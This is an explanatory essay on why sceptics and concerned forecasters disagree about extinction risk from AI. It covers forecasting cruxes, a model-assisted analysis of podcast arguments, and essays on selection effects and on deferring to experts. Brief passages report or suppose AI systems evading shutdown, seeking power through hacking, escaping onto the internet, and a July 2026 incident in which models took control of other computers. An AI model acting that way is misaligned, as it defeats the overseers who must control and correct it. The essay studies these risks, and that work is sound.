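The researchers used a logarithmic scale instead, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Their published score for Alice matches a standard formula, in which a change from an old estimate q to a new estimate p counts as:

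change = p × log₁₀(p / q) + (1 − p) × log₁₀((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Alice's rise to 28% counts as 0.0080 and her fall to 15.7% as 0.0027, so:

value of information = 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.0045

Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217 to her. The question about copying and shutdown is therefore worth about 2% of perfect knowledge, close to the value of the best questions the concerned group found.

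The same arithmetic limits what a sceptic can expect to learn. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever rise to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. So sceptics' low scores don't show that they are closed-minded.

### What would change their minds

These were among the strongest cruxes for one group or the other. Each number is a separate median, so the numbers within a row may not be exactly consistent.

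| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.00% / 0.02% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1.00% / 0.10% |
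| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

For each group, the most valuable question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were more likely using their peers' views as a gauge of evidence than deferring to them, though deference may have played a part. If superforecasters became alarmed by 2030, a sceptic could infer that something alarming had happened, without yet knowing what it was.

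Participants, especially the sceptics, gave much less weight to whether people on the other side changed their minds. One question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates by 2030. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered it said that this would make no difference to their own estimate. One explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so if they didn't convince him now, he wasn't sure he should follow them later. In 2026, two of the five, Christiano and Soares, were still warning of catastrophe. If neither halves his estimate by 2030, the other three would all have to halve theirs to meet the condition.

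The question about evaluators was expected to reduce disagreement between the groups the most. It concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or any similar group. In about 40% of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, one of the question's two versions was expected to reduce disagreement most.

The effect was still small. In the pair with the middle score, a sceptic called Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and a concerned participant called Yael put it at 22.9%. If evaluators found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% while Blake's would hardly change, so the gap would widen from 22.7 points to 30.3. If they didn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. Blake saw a 15% chance of such a finding and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. At that probability, the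 expected gap is about 21.7 points:

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

(Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48, a reduction of about 5%, because they scored disagreement on a logarithmic scale.)

Even this reduction depends on whose probability one uses. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points with Yael's 31.5% but falls to 20.9 with Blake's 15%. Yael therefore has no reason to expect the answer to bring them closer, while Blake expects it to, mainly because Blake thinks Yael will probably turn out to have been too worried.

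In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, the models got onto the internet and took control of other computers. This bears on the question but doesn't settle it, because evaluators would have to conclude that leading models can do all three things outside a test. Another crux was whether developers would try to disable an expensive AI system after it had sought power, which could include hacking. The median sceptic gave this a 5% chance by 2030, but would raise their estimate of catastrophe only to 0.2% if it happened.

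Some popular subjects of debate had no informational value for the median person in either group. They included faster economic growth in the United States, compulsory testing of AI systems, and at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence. One concerned participant said these demonstrations would not be hard to produce. Another question asked whether AI would solve new mathematical problems. The answer now looks likely to be yes, given the advances Christiano described in his lecture. But a positive answer would hardly have changed the sceptics' estimates, and the concerned group's median would have been slightly lower with it than without it.

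People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to have little effect on their estimates, yet three lowered their estimates during the project because of the political response, one from 60% to 30%. More time to think could also reverse an answer. The concerned group considered two AI-caused disasters with a large and increasing number of deaths, first for ten minutes and later for an hour. Their median estimate of catastrophe if this happened was 37% after ten minutes but 17% after an hour, which was below their original estimate.

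### Closer agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both strongly expected that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work (median 90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). They also gave similar probabilities that AI would do great harm at some point in the next thousand years, but the sceptics expected it later:

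| AI first causes a very bad outcome | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

(The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each number is a separate median.)

The two groups agree less than they appear to, because people can give the same total while fearing different things. A "very bad outcome" could be extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. On whether AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, the groups' medians were still 0.02% and 12%.

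The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics expected this later because they thought a few important tasks would need people for a long time, robots would lag behind software, and society might choose not to use powerful AI widely. They gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

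The reader who objected to the focus on extinction also found the question about displacement hard to interpret, because displacement might include people following the advice of trustworthy AI systems or gradually merging with AI. Some participants said they wouldn't necessarily regard displacement as bad. The 405-year gap may therefore partly reflect different ideas of what displacement means.

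### Why the debate changed so little

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: too little engagement, different expectations for the years to 2030, different expectations for the longer term, and deeper differences in how people reason.

They found moderate evidence against the first. At the end of the project, both groups listed the best arguments on each side, and their lists were much the same. The concerned group knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and distrusted theories without real examples. The sceptics knew that the concerned group saw alignment as an unsolved technical problem and thought companies had incentives to be careless.

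However, being able to summarise an argument doesn't show that someone has considered it fairly. Some participants also complained that the other side misunderstood them. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and one sceptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group.

The way the organisers chose participants also made agreement less likely. The sceptics had already spent months in a tournament on the same subject and kept their estimates below 1%. Most of the concerned participants worked on the problem or knew it well. People whose views were less settled might have changed them more, as the newcomers at the Harvard event did, so the result is weak evidence of how debate would affect the public.

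Different expectations for the period to 2030 explained little of the disagreement, since no single question would be expected to remove much more than 5% of it for a typical pair. The researchers did not ask how people would react to several surprises at once, and a combination might matter much more than any single surprise. Longer-term expectations explained more. The groups differed on how soon AI would far surpass humans in every relevant way, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, whether AI could kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

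The participants couldn't settle their differences by pointing to facts, because they disagreed about what counts as good evidence. For example, ten of the 22 participants said they would be more worried if the world economy grew by 15% in a single year, which would be extraordinary. Eight said they would be less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

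The institute also wonders whether personality played a part. Sceptics spent more time on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, which could mean they were more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences, but nobody tested either trait.

### Base rates or the details of the case

The sceptics usually started from base rates, which are how often similar things have happened before. Humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, new technologies usually take a long time to spread, and many confident predictions of disaster have failed. One sceptic gave the example of the fear that computers would crash in the year 2000. Blake said in a call that "reality usually overwhelms theory".

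This is a serious reason to distrust a long argument about an unprecedented event. Each step can sound plausible even when the steps are unlikely to all be true, and one missing step can invalidate the whole argument. A vivid story about how AI takes over also makes it easy to forget the many other ways events could go. On this view, the sceptics were right to wait for demonstrations, and no amount of discussion should have changed their minds much.

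The concerned group thought that AI would change the world too much for most base rates to apply. They also had their own precedent in the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. Nobody can look up which comparison is right. Humanity's survival so far is also weak evidence about a new kind of danger, especially since any species able to examine its own record must have survived up to that point.

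A participant called Teshi noticed that the two sides were multiplying different lists. Sceptics listed what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and concerned participants listed what would have to go right for it to survive. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. If catastrophe requires four failures, each with a 20% chance given the ones before, the risk is:

0.2⁴ = 0.16%

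If survival requires three successes, each with a 90% chance given the ones before, the risk is:

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

These results are close to the two groups' starting medians, though none of the individual probabilities is extreme. Both calculations are valid, but they can't both describe the same world. A sceptic who uses the first should check whether one failure would make the next more likely, and whether other routes to catastrophe exist. A concerned person who uses the second should check whether every success is necessary, since a shutdown might still work after an attempt at alignment has failed.

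The sceptics' critics also have a point about confidence. A sceptic who gave a 1% chance that the concerned group's 20% estimate was right would have to put the risk at 0.2% or more, above the sceptics' final median of 0.12%. One participant, Wesley, argued that when comparisons point in different directions, nobody should start with an extremely confident estimate. This argument is strongest against sceptics like Claire, who put the probability at one in a billion. A sceptic could reply that the same rule would force people to take every elaborate prophecy seriously, when few prophecies deserve even a 1% chance.

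Neither relying on base rates nor reasoning from the details of a case is always more rational. Base rates protect people from persuasive stories but work badly when something is new. Case-specific reasoning can help people spot a new danger early, but it can also lead to mistakes that nobody discovers until the predicted event fails to happen.

### How the tournament's short-range forecasts turned out

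By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these with the forecasts from 2022. AI had progressed faster than both groups expected. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
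| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters had expected the gold medal in 2035 and the experts in 2030. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

These errors are a good reason to trust superforecasters less on the speed of AI progress. The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, the combined evidence would favor the experts as the better guides by about 65 to 1. But the same rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four, so the real ratio is probably much closer to 4 to 1 than to 65 to 1.

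The experts also thought most of these outcomes unlikely, so they deserve only limited credit. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Different experts answered the questions on climate and AI, but the pattern raises the possibility that specialists generally expect their own field to move fast, and that this happened to be right for AI.

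The check also gives some support to base rates. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. Such rules work best on those kinds of questions, and the AI benchmark questions were neither kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* adds that both groups did much better than educated members of the public, so the forecasters had real skill even though individually they didn't beat the rules.

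None of this shows which group is right about extinction. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. One reason may be that the people most and least worried about AI made similar forecasts about many of the tournament's short-range indicators, so the results for 2025 can't show whose view of 2100 is more accurate.

Faster progress also addresses only part of the sceptics' case. Suppose that a sceptic arrives at 0.12% by multiplying a 10% chance that AI will far surpass humans early enough to threaten them before 2100 by a 1.2% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. (These numbers are invented too.) If recent progress made this sceptic certain of the first part, their estimate should rise tenfold, but only to 1.2%. The rest of the gap depends on what goals such systems would have, whether they could kill nearly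 everyone and how people would respond, and a mathematics benchmark measures none of these.

A tenfold rise would still matter. Several sceptics in the 2023 collaboration already considered a 1% risk high, and one said that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing most of humanity should lead to the same policies.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the experts will again have been closer on how fast AI would advance, but the forecasters will still have to judge whether such a system is likely to turn against people.

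## The premises on which podcast guests disagree

The adversarial collaboration between sceptics and worried experts involved only 22 people. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) studied a much larger body of argument, the interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Fridman often interviews a guest for two or three hours and asks for the reasons behind their views. The September 2026 revision of the paper covers almost every episode from April 2018 to March 2026. Truong and colleagues found that guests with opposing views on existential risk disagree mostly about what AI will do and why, and much less about values.

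### How language models took the interviews apart

The researchers gave most of the work to three language models. At each step DeepSeek and Claude worked separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision. The models did the following:

1. They summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, leaving out Fridman's side of the conversation.
2. They extracted the guest's conclusions and the chain of premises behind each one, including premises the guest had left unsaid.
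3. They labelled each conclusion by topic and as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.
4. For three topics, including existential risk, they paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one and asked whether one person could hold both. If not, the pair disagreed.
5. In each disagreeing pair, they looked for premises that could not both be true. They called a conflict a root if it did not depend on any other conflict.

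They sorted the premises into five types:

| Type | What the premise states | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Current fact | Something is or was the case | Nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely |
| Forecast | Something will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually |
| Cause | One thing produces, prevents or changes another | If some AI systems go rogue, people can use good ones against them |
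| Definition | What a term covers | Claims that nobody can test are speculation, not science |
| Value | Something is good, bad or worth doing | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof |

### Yann LeCun against Roman Yampolskiy

The main worked example compares two interviews from 2024. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, thought people exaggerate the catastrophic risks. Yampolskiy thought superintelligent AI would almost certainly destroy civilisation.

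LeCun argues that superintelligence will not arrive in a single event. He expects developers to first build systems about as smart as a cat, and to add guardrails as they make them smarter. Because many groups will be building AI, he says, good systems can police rogue ones. He also argues that AI will not want to dominate, because that desire belongs to social species such as chimpanzees, and that people will build AI to obey them. He compares making AI safe to making jet engines very reliable, which engineers did over decades without first discovering a general principle of safety. He says breakthroughs have always led to countermeasures.

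Yampolskiy compares permanent AI safety to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that AI systems will keep improving, eventually modify themselves, and encounter malicious people, so keeping them safe would mean writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. He says formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it, and a system that rewrites itself can store parts of its code elsewhere. He adds that humanity would get no second chance after an existential failure, unlike someone who can get a new password after being hacked.

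The models found seven conflicts between these chains and classed three as roots:

| Root question | LeCun | Yampolskiy | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? | Yes, through a series of smarter systems | No, systems will modify themselves and escape control | Forecast |
| Can good AI systems make a catastrophe recoverable? | Yes, by fighting the rogue ones | No, an existential failure is final | Cause |
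| Does the history of countermeasures apply here? | Yes, it is a continuing cat-and-mouse game | No, people could recover from earlier mistakes | Current fact |

According to the models, the other four conflicts follow from the first. They concern whether guardrails added step by step can work, whether developers can guarantee that AI will obey, whether better AI is also safer AI, and whether the jet engine or the perpetual motion machine is the better comparison.

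The interviews give reason to doubt that ordering. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy agrees that defenders could keep up for a while, and says he could accept his predictions taking decades instead of years to come true. He also fears sudden jumps, such as a model becoming superintelligent partway through training, but his argument doesn't depend on them. If slower progress wouldn't change his conclusion, the four technical disputes probably don't depend on how fast AI advances.

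The other two roots conflict with Yampolskiy's premise that there is no second chance, which seems to be the main point of disagreement. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun calls it "ridiculous" to think that getting the design slightly wrong would kill everyone. This is his most direct answer to Yampolskiy's argument, but the models left it out of LeCun's chain. LeCun also says that nobody will have a mathematical proof that an AI system is safe, so he and Yampolskiy agree that there will be no guarantee. They disagree about whether people would survive the mistakes.

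LeCun and Yampolskiy also have different systems in mind. LeCun accepts that today's language models are not controllable, and hopes they will be replaced by a different design that would have to pursue an objective with guardrails built in. Fridman read Yampolskiy a post in which LeCun said that people build AI and therefore control it. Yampolskiy replied that this was true of older programs, but that developers now grow a model like a plant and then test it to find out what it can do. Someone could agree with Yampolskiy about language models and with LeCun about the new design.

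Truong and colleagues say the disagreement comes down to three researchable questions. But the question of second chances is hard to research, because people can study only the failures they survive. LeCun could cite the July 2026 incident at OpenAI as a mistake that developers can learn from. Yampolskiy could reply, as he told Fridman, that the damage an AI system does is proportional to its abilities, and that small accidents act like vaccines, making people less worried about the next system.

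### What the opposed pairs disagree about

The models found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one gives 87 × 106 = 9,222 pairs. The researchers dropped 40 pairs in which both conclusions came from the same person, leaving 9,182.

The models classified 7,526 of these pairs (82%) as disagreeing. The figure is below 100% because people can take opposite attitudes without contradicting each other. For example, the roboticist Sergey Levine said that current risks come from unreliable systems and human misuse, not from systems being too capable. The models labelled this claim optimistic about existential risk, but someone who fears future systems could agree with it.

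If every premise were equally likely to cause a conflict, each type's share of the roots would match its share of all premises. It didn't:

| Premise type | Share of premises | Share of roots |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Causal claims and forecasts together made up 39% of the premises but 66% of the roots. These combined figures are more reliable than separate figures for each type, because the two types are hard to tell apart. For example, the models labelled LeCun's claim about good AI systems fighting rogue ones as causal, but it is also a prediction about systems that don't exist yet.

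The 7,526 pairs provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would, because each conclusion appears in around 100 of them. Truong and colleagues accounted for this by resampling the conclusions instead of the pairs. They still found that forecasts exceeded their expected share of the roots by 11 to 19 percentage points, and causal claims by 6 to 17. These ranges are probably still a little too narrow, because a guest who reached several conclusions counts several times.

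Truong and colleagues summarize the debate as one between design and emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as a product whose behavior its makers can anticipate and control, while pessimists expect it to develop abilities and failures that nobody foresaw.

The low share of conflicts over values can't be explained simply by the method missing them, because the same models found many more in a debate about AI and human relationships, where values accounted for 30% of the roots. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded an AI companion company, said that 80% of conversations with its chatbot made users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman argued from a preference for human company and didn't dispute such benefits.

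The models may still have missed some disagreement about values. Guests often leave their values unsaid, and the models supplied 42.5% of the value premises themselves. When a guest warns of a disaster, a model is likely to add that disasters are bad, which nobody disputes. But some guests did disagree about how bad human extinction would be. One argued that extinction caused by AI would be less bad than extinction caused by a disease, because AI might go on to do something interesting. Three chains included the opposing argument that a world without consciousness would have no value.

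The five types also don't include a separate one for disagreements about evidence, which mattered a great deal in the adversarial collaboration. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen told Fridman that arguments for existential risk are untestable and self-contradictory. The models compared this with Yudkowsky's account of how an AI system could find security flaws, escape onto the internet and improve itself unobserved. They classed one root of the disagreement as factual and the other as causal, although both concern whether the argument is acceptable at all. Truong and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their scheme.

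### Who uses more premises

Across all topics, from jobs to privacy, pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises (5.85 on average) than optimistic ones (5.47) or neutral ones (5.33). Adjusting for the topic and the guest's background narrows the gap between pessimistic and optimistic conclusions from about 0.4 premises to 0.3.

Each extra premise is one more that could be false, so a longer chain is not necessarily a better argument. The pattern also doesn't hold in every pair, since LeCun's chain has 15 premises and Yampolskiy's has eight. The number of premises may also depend on the interviewer, because a guest who faces more objections will probably state more premises in reply. Fridman, for example, told Yampolskiy that he was often playing devil's advocate.

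### Arguments about the other side's psychology

In an appendix, Truong and colleagues list every causal explanation that the models found in the chains about existential risk. Most are about AI, but a few are about why other people believe what they do. These are the explanations of other people's beliefs, with some of the most common arguments about AI for comparison:

| Argument | Side | Chains | Speakers |
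|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity | Pessimistic | 14 | 12 |
| There is no credible near-term path to superintelligence | Optimistic | 10 | 10 |
| AI lacks the evolved drives that would make it a threat | Optimistic | 6 | 5 |
| Complacency and denial delay safety work | Pessimistic | 6 | 6 |
| Fiction and culture have taught people to fear AI | Optimistic | 2 | 2 |
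| Prominent men in science fear losing their status to AI | Optimistic | 1 | 1 |
| Belief in AI doom resembles a religion | Optimistic | 1 | 1 |

The optimists' three psychological explanations account for four of the 101 entries on their side. Four more chains mix a similar point with others, in claims that fear of doom holds back progress and that people can use it to control regulation. The charge that the warnings are marketing has no entry of its own.

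These numbers are counts of chains of reasoning that lead to a conclusion about existential risk, not of every remark on the subject. A guest who only jokes about *Terminator* adds nothing to the count, and a guest who returns to the subject five times to support the same conclusion may add only one chain.

The counts therefore understate how often guests explained away the other side's views. LeCun spent several minutes of his interview on the psychology of people he called doomers. He said people naturally fear new technology and once expected electricity and trains to kill them. The appendix has no entry for this argument. He may since have put more weight on motives. Belshaw (2026), in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, summarizes a keynote LeCun gave that year as saying that fears about AI are overblown, probably so that regulation destroys open-source alternatives.

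The pessimists' six chains about complacency differ from the optimists' four because complacency can itself make catastrophe more likely. People in denial may fail to prepare, so complacency supports Carlsmith's premise that people will fail to stop power-seeking systems. Status anxiety among scientists could explain their warnings, but it doesn't make catastrophe more likely.

### How far to trust the extracted arguments

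Two doctoral students checked the extraction. They first extracted the arguments themselves from 30 of the summaries, then reviewed what the models had extracted from the same summaries. In November 2025, one or both students had reservations about 11 of 109 chains. With a newer version in June 2026, they accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation and found nothing invented.

This is good evidence that the models could turn a summary into a chain. But the students worked from model-written summaries, so they could not tell what the summaries had left out or got wrong. LeCun's chain contains such an error. It attributes to him Fridman's remark that people have no significant incentive to give AI a desire to dominate. LeCun replied that there are all kinds of incentives to make AI submissive.

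The students also didn't check the later steps, which produced the main results. For those steps, Truong and colleagues report how often the models agreed with each other. All three gave the same answer on whether two conclusions conflicted in 86% of the pairs about existential risk. DeepSeek and Claude both found 74% of the conflicts between premises, and both matched the final decision on which conflicts were roots 73% of the time. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the models may make the same mistakes. But the main finding doesn't depend on identifying the roots, because causal claims and forecasts are also overrepresented among all the conflicts.

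Fridman invites people he finds interesting, so the counts don't measure how common an argument is among experts. The pairs also don't account for when each guest spoke. One sets Bostrom, in episode 83, against the chemist Lee Cronin, in episode 404. Some conflicts between forecasts may exist only because one guest spoke before ChatGPT's release and the other after it.

Truong and colleagues assume only that guests were trying to be coherent, not that they were sincere, and don't claim to have found what caused anyone's beliefs. As with written reasons in surveys, the reasons guests give may differ from what convinced them. If an interviewer keeps asking "why?", even a guest who mostly trusts their colleagues will give premises.

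The study also has no data on listeners, who hear more than a guest's premises. When Fridman introduced Yampolskiy on the podcast, he said that Yampolskiy had written a book on the subject and that engineers building the most advanced AI usually put the risk between 1% and 20%, far below Yampolskiy's figure. A listener could take the book as a sign of expertise, or the engineers' range as a sign that Yampolskiy is an outlier, without weighing his argument.

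Researchers studying listeners could still use the extracted chains to choose what to ask. A listener who sides with LeCun may have decided that people could recover from an AI system's mistakes, or may simply trust a famous scientist. If they side with him but also think a single failure could kill everyone, they are probably not relying on his argument.

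## When relying on credibility is reasonable

A podcast listener who sides with a famous scientist without checking his premises isn't necessarily careless. Nobody has time to test every alarming claim, and someone who tests one badly may end up further from the truth than someone who trusts the right expert. People who worry about extinction from AI sometimes reply that doubters haven't engaged with the arguments, and that those who have mostly agree. That would be a strong reply if studying the arguments had convinced them, but the same pattern can arise in another way.

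### Who is left at the end of a long argument

The economist Philip Trammell described a selection effect in an essay that Noosphere89 (2025) quoted on LessWrong under the title *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* People come across an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money or that Sikhism is true, and listen to a first round of arguments. Those who aren't convinced leave. The rest raise objections, hear a second round, and so on. After a few rounds, most of the people who know the arguments well believe the claim, because the others left before hearing the later ones.

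Suppose that 1,000 people meet a five-step argument, and 40% of those remaining leave at each step:

| Step | Hear it | Leave | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| 2 | 600 | 240 | 360 |
| 3 | 360 | 144 | 216 |
| 4 | 216 | 86 | 130 |
| 5 | 130 | 52 | 78 |

All 78 people who finish are convinced, and these numbers would be the same whether or not the argument is sound. They can truthfully say that 60% of the people who heard all five steps (78 of 130) agree with them, although only 8% of those who started do. They can also say that whichever step a sceptic rejects, most people who considered that step accepted it. Trammell points out how secure this position feels.

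The number of people who leave is more informative than the number of finishers who agree. If every step were obvious to anyone competent, perhaps 5% would leave at each step and 774 people would reach the end. Researchers testing a drug face the same problem when patients stop taking it. They usually count everyone who started, because the patients who stay on a drug are often the ones it suits.

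So AI safety specialists may be more worried than other researchers, but that doesn't show that studying the arguments made them worried. Trammell's remedy would be to choose people at random and have them hear all the arguments. Gates's interviews came fairly close, since most of the 97 researchers had never heard of AI alignment. Fifty-five of them accepted the argument about unintended goals, but that is only one step of the case, and the researchers had agreed to be interviewed. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration heard far more and hardly changed their minds, but the organisers had picked them for their scepticism. Sceptics' discussions are also selective, because people who think the whole subject is silly mostly discuss it with others who stopped at the first step of the argument.

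A weak opening can protect the rest of an argument from criticism, even if nobody intends it to. Noosphere89 quotes a comparison with advance-fee scams, in which an implausible story drives away the people who would cause trouble later. If an argument's first step repels 90% of 1,000 listeners, only 100 will examine the second, so the later steps will meet few critics. A rude author can have the same effect by putting off readers who might have found a mistake.

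### What the dropouts' judgments are worth

Each of the 922 people who left made a judgment about one step. The judgments of the 400 who left at the first step are evidence about that step only, but they still matter to the conclusion, because an argument of this kind fails if any step fails. If everyone had stayed and judged every step as the others did, 92% would have rejected at least one.

The obvious reply is that some people left without a reason. They were busy or bored, or the idea sounded odd, and their leaving is no evidence against the step they happened to be on. Suppose this was true of half the people who left. Then of every 100 people at each step, 20 left without judging it, 20 rejected it and 60 accepted it. Three quarters of those who made a judgment accepted the step, so if everyone had judged all five steps in the same way, the share accepting the whole argument would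 be:

0.75⁵ ≈ 24%

That is three times the original 8%, but still a minority. A majority would accept the whole argument only if about 78% of the people who left had done so without a reason. It would therefore be useful to know why people stop reading about AI risk, but hardly anyone has asked them.

The quality of people's reasons for rejecting the argument also matters. Raemon, a LessWrong commenter, was wary of the case for AI risk at first because clever people might have made it convincing even if it wasn't true. Raemon came to find it more credible after reading critics' replies over about four years, because they didn't seem to understand or address the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad objections are some evidence for a claim, but thought that selection effects make this evidence weak.

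One good reason to side with Noosphere89 here is that an objection someone thought of in ten minutes is a poor guide to the best objection available. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere quotes a discussion among forecasters about people who "bounce off" the subject, such as neuroscientists who doubt that larger models will be enough or engineers who find progress slow. If pressed for their reasons, these people probably wouldn't give very good answers, and specialists worried about the risk would have rebuttals ready. Their case might be much stronger if they had spent years on it.

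The warnings could still be true. Sempere still put the chance of catastrophe at about 10% and objected mainly to estimates of 80% or more.

### When the argument makes the speaker irrelevant

In his 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky defended relying on arguments rather than credibility wherever possible. He imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If neither gives reasons, the listener should believe the geologist. If both make equally good technical cases, with references that check out, the geologist keeps at most a small advantage.

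His reasoning is that true claims tend to have good evidence behind them, and the evidence convinces experts. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good evidence exists. Someone who already has the evidence doesn't need the sign:

P(claim is true | argument and expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

Yudkowsky compares this to a lawn sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Once they learn that the sprinkler is on, they should put it at 90%, and the fact that it is night no longer affects the estimate.

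Judging an argument without relying on the speaker's credibility works only if the listener can follow the argument and the speaker has given all of it, including whatever the speaker took on trust from others. The economist Robin Hanson said this is rare, and that people often present a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought people still defer too much when they could evaluate part of an argument themselves. A later commenter worried that people can also defer too little, because one flaw can ruin an argument, a partial check may miss it, and popular cranks are good at making audiences overestimate their own understanding.

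Yudkowsky also accepts that people can never entirely avoid relying on authority. A better expert is more likely to know of counterevidence, and judging a single step in an argument can take decades of experience. He says, for example, that people who check the evidence on global warming themselves will do worse than people who choose an authority, because so many different observations bear on the subject.

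Whether it is reasonable to rely on a speaker's credibility about AI risk depends on the premise. A patient reader needs no credentials to check Thorstad's point that an agent can find power useful without pursuing it at any cost. But whether current training methods will produce dangerous goals depends on technical evidence and on judgments that most readers can't reproduce, so it matters a lot whether the speaker has trained large models. This also applies to Yudkowsky's warnings.

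### When a convincing argument is no evidence

Scott Alexander gives the best case for ignoring some arguments in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019). When he was young he read *Ages in Chaos*, in which Immanuel Velikovsky rewrites ancient history, and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on. He stopped going back and forth after he read other cranks, whose theories were almost as convincing as Velikovsky's but contradicted each other, so most of them had to be wrong. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

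This follows from the formula for updating on a warning, applied to an argument instead of a speaker:

new odds = old odds × (chance it convinces you if it is sound / chance it convinces you if it is not)

If sound and unsound arguments about ancient history each convince Alexander 90% of the time, the ratio is 1 and he should keep his old estimate. If unsound ones convinced him only 30% of the time, the ratio would be 3 and he should update. How much he should update depends on how well he can tell sound arguments from unsound ones, which isn't the same as how intelligent he is.

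Ignoring arguments in this way is reasonable only if the reader is a poor judge of the field and has better judges to rely on. Alexander does it only with notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, though he suspects that taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for 99% of people 99% of the time. He says people who never learn to ignore such arguments are more likely to become Velikovskians or terrorists, but admits that only they can discover that something everyone believes is wrong.

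The second requirement is hard to meet for anyone who wants to dismiss AI risk on credibility alone, because AI researchers don't agree that the risk can be dismissed in the way historians agree that Velikovsky was wrong. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median estimates of the risk have been between 5% and 10%, depending on the round and the wording of the question. A reader who defers to those researchers without weighing any arguments should therefore be somewhat worried. Ignoring the researchers as well just leaves the reader with whatever view they started with. Alexander notes that people reject beliefs that sound "weird", and that in some circles it is weird to believe that astrology doesn't work.

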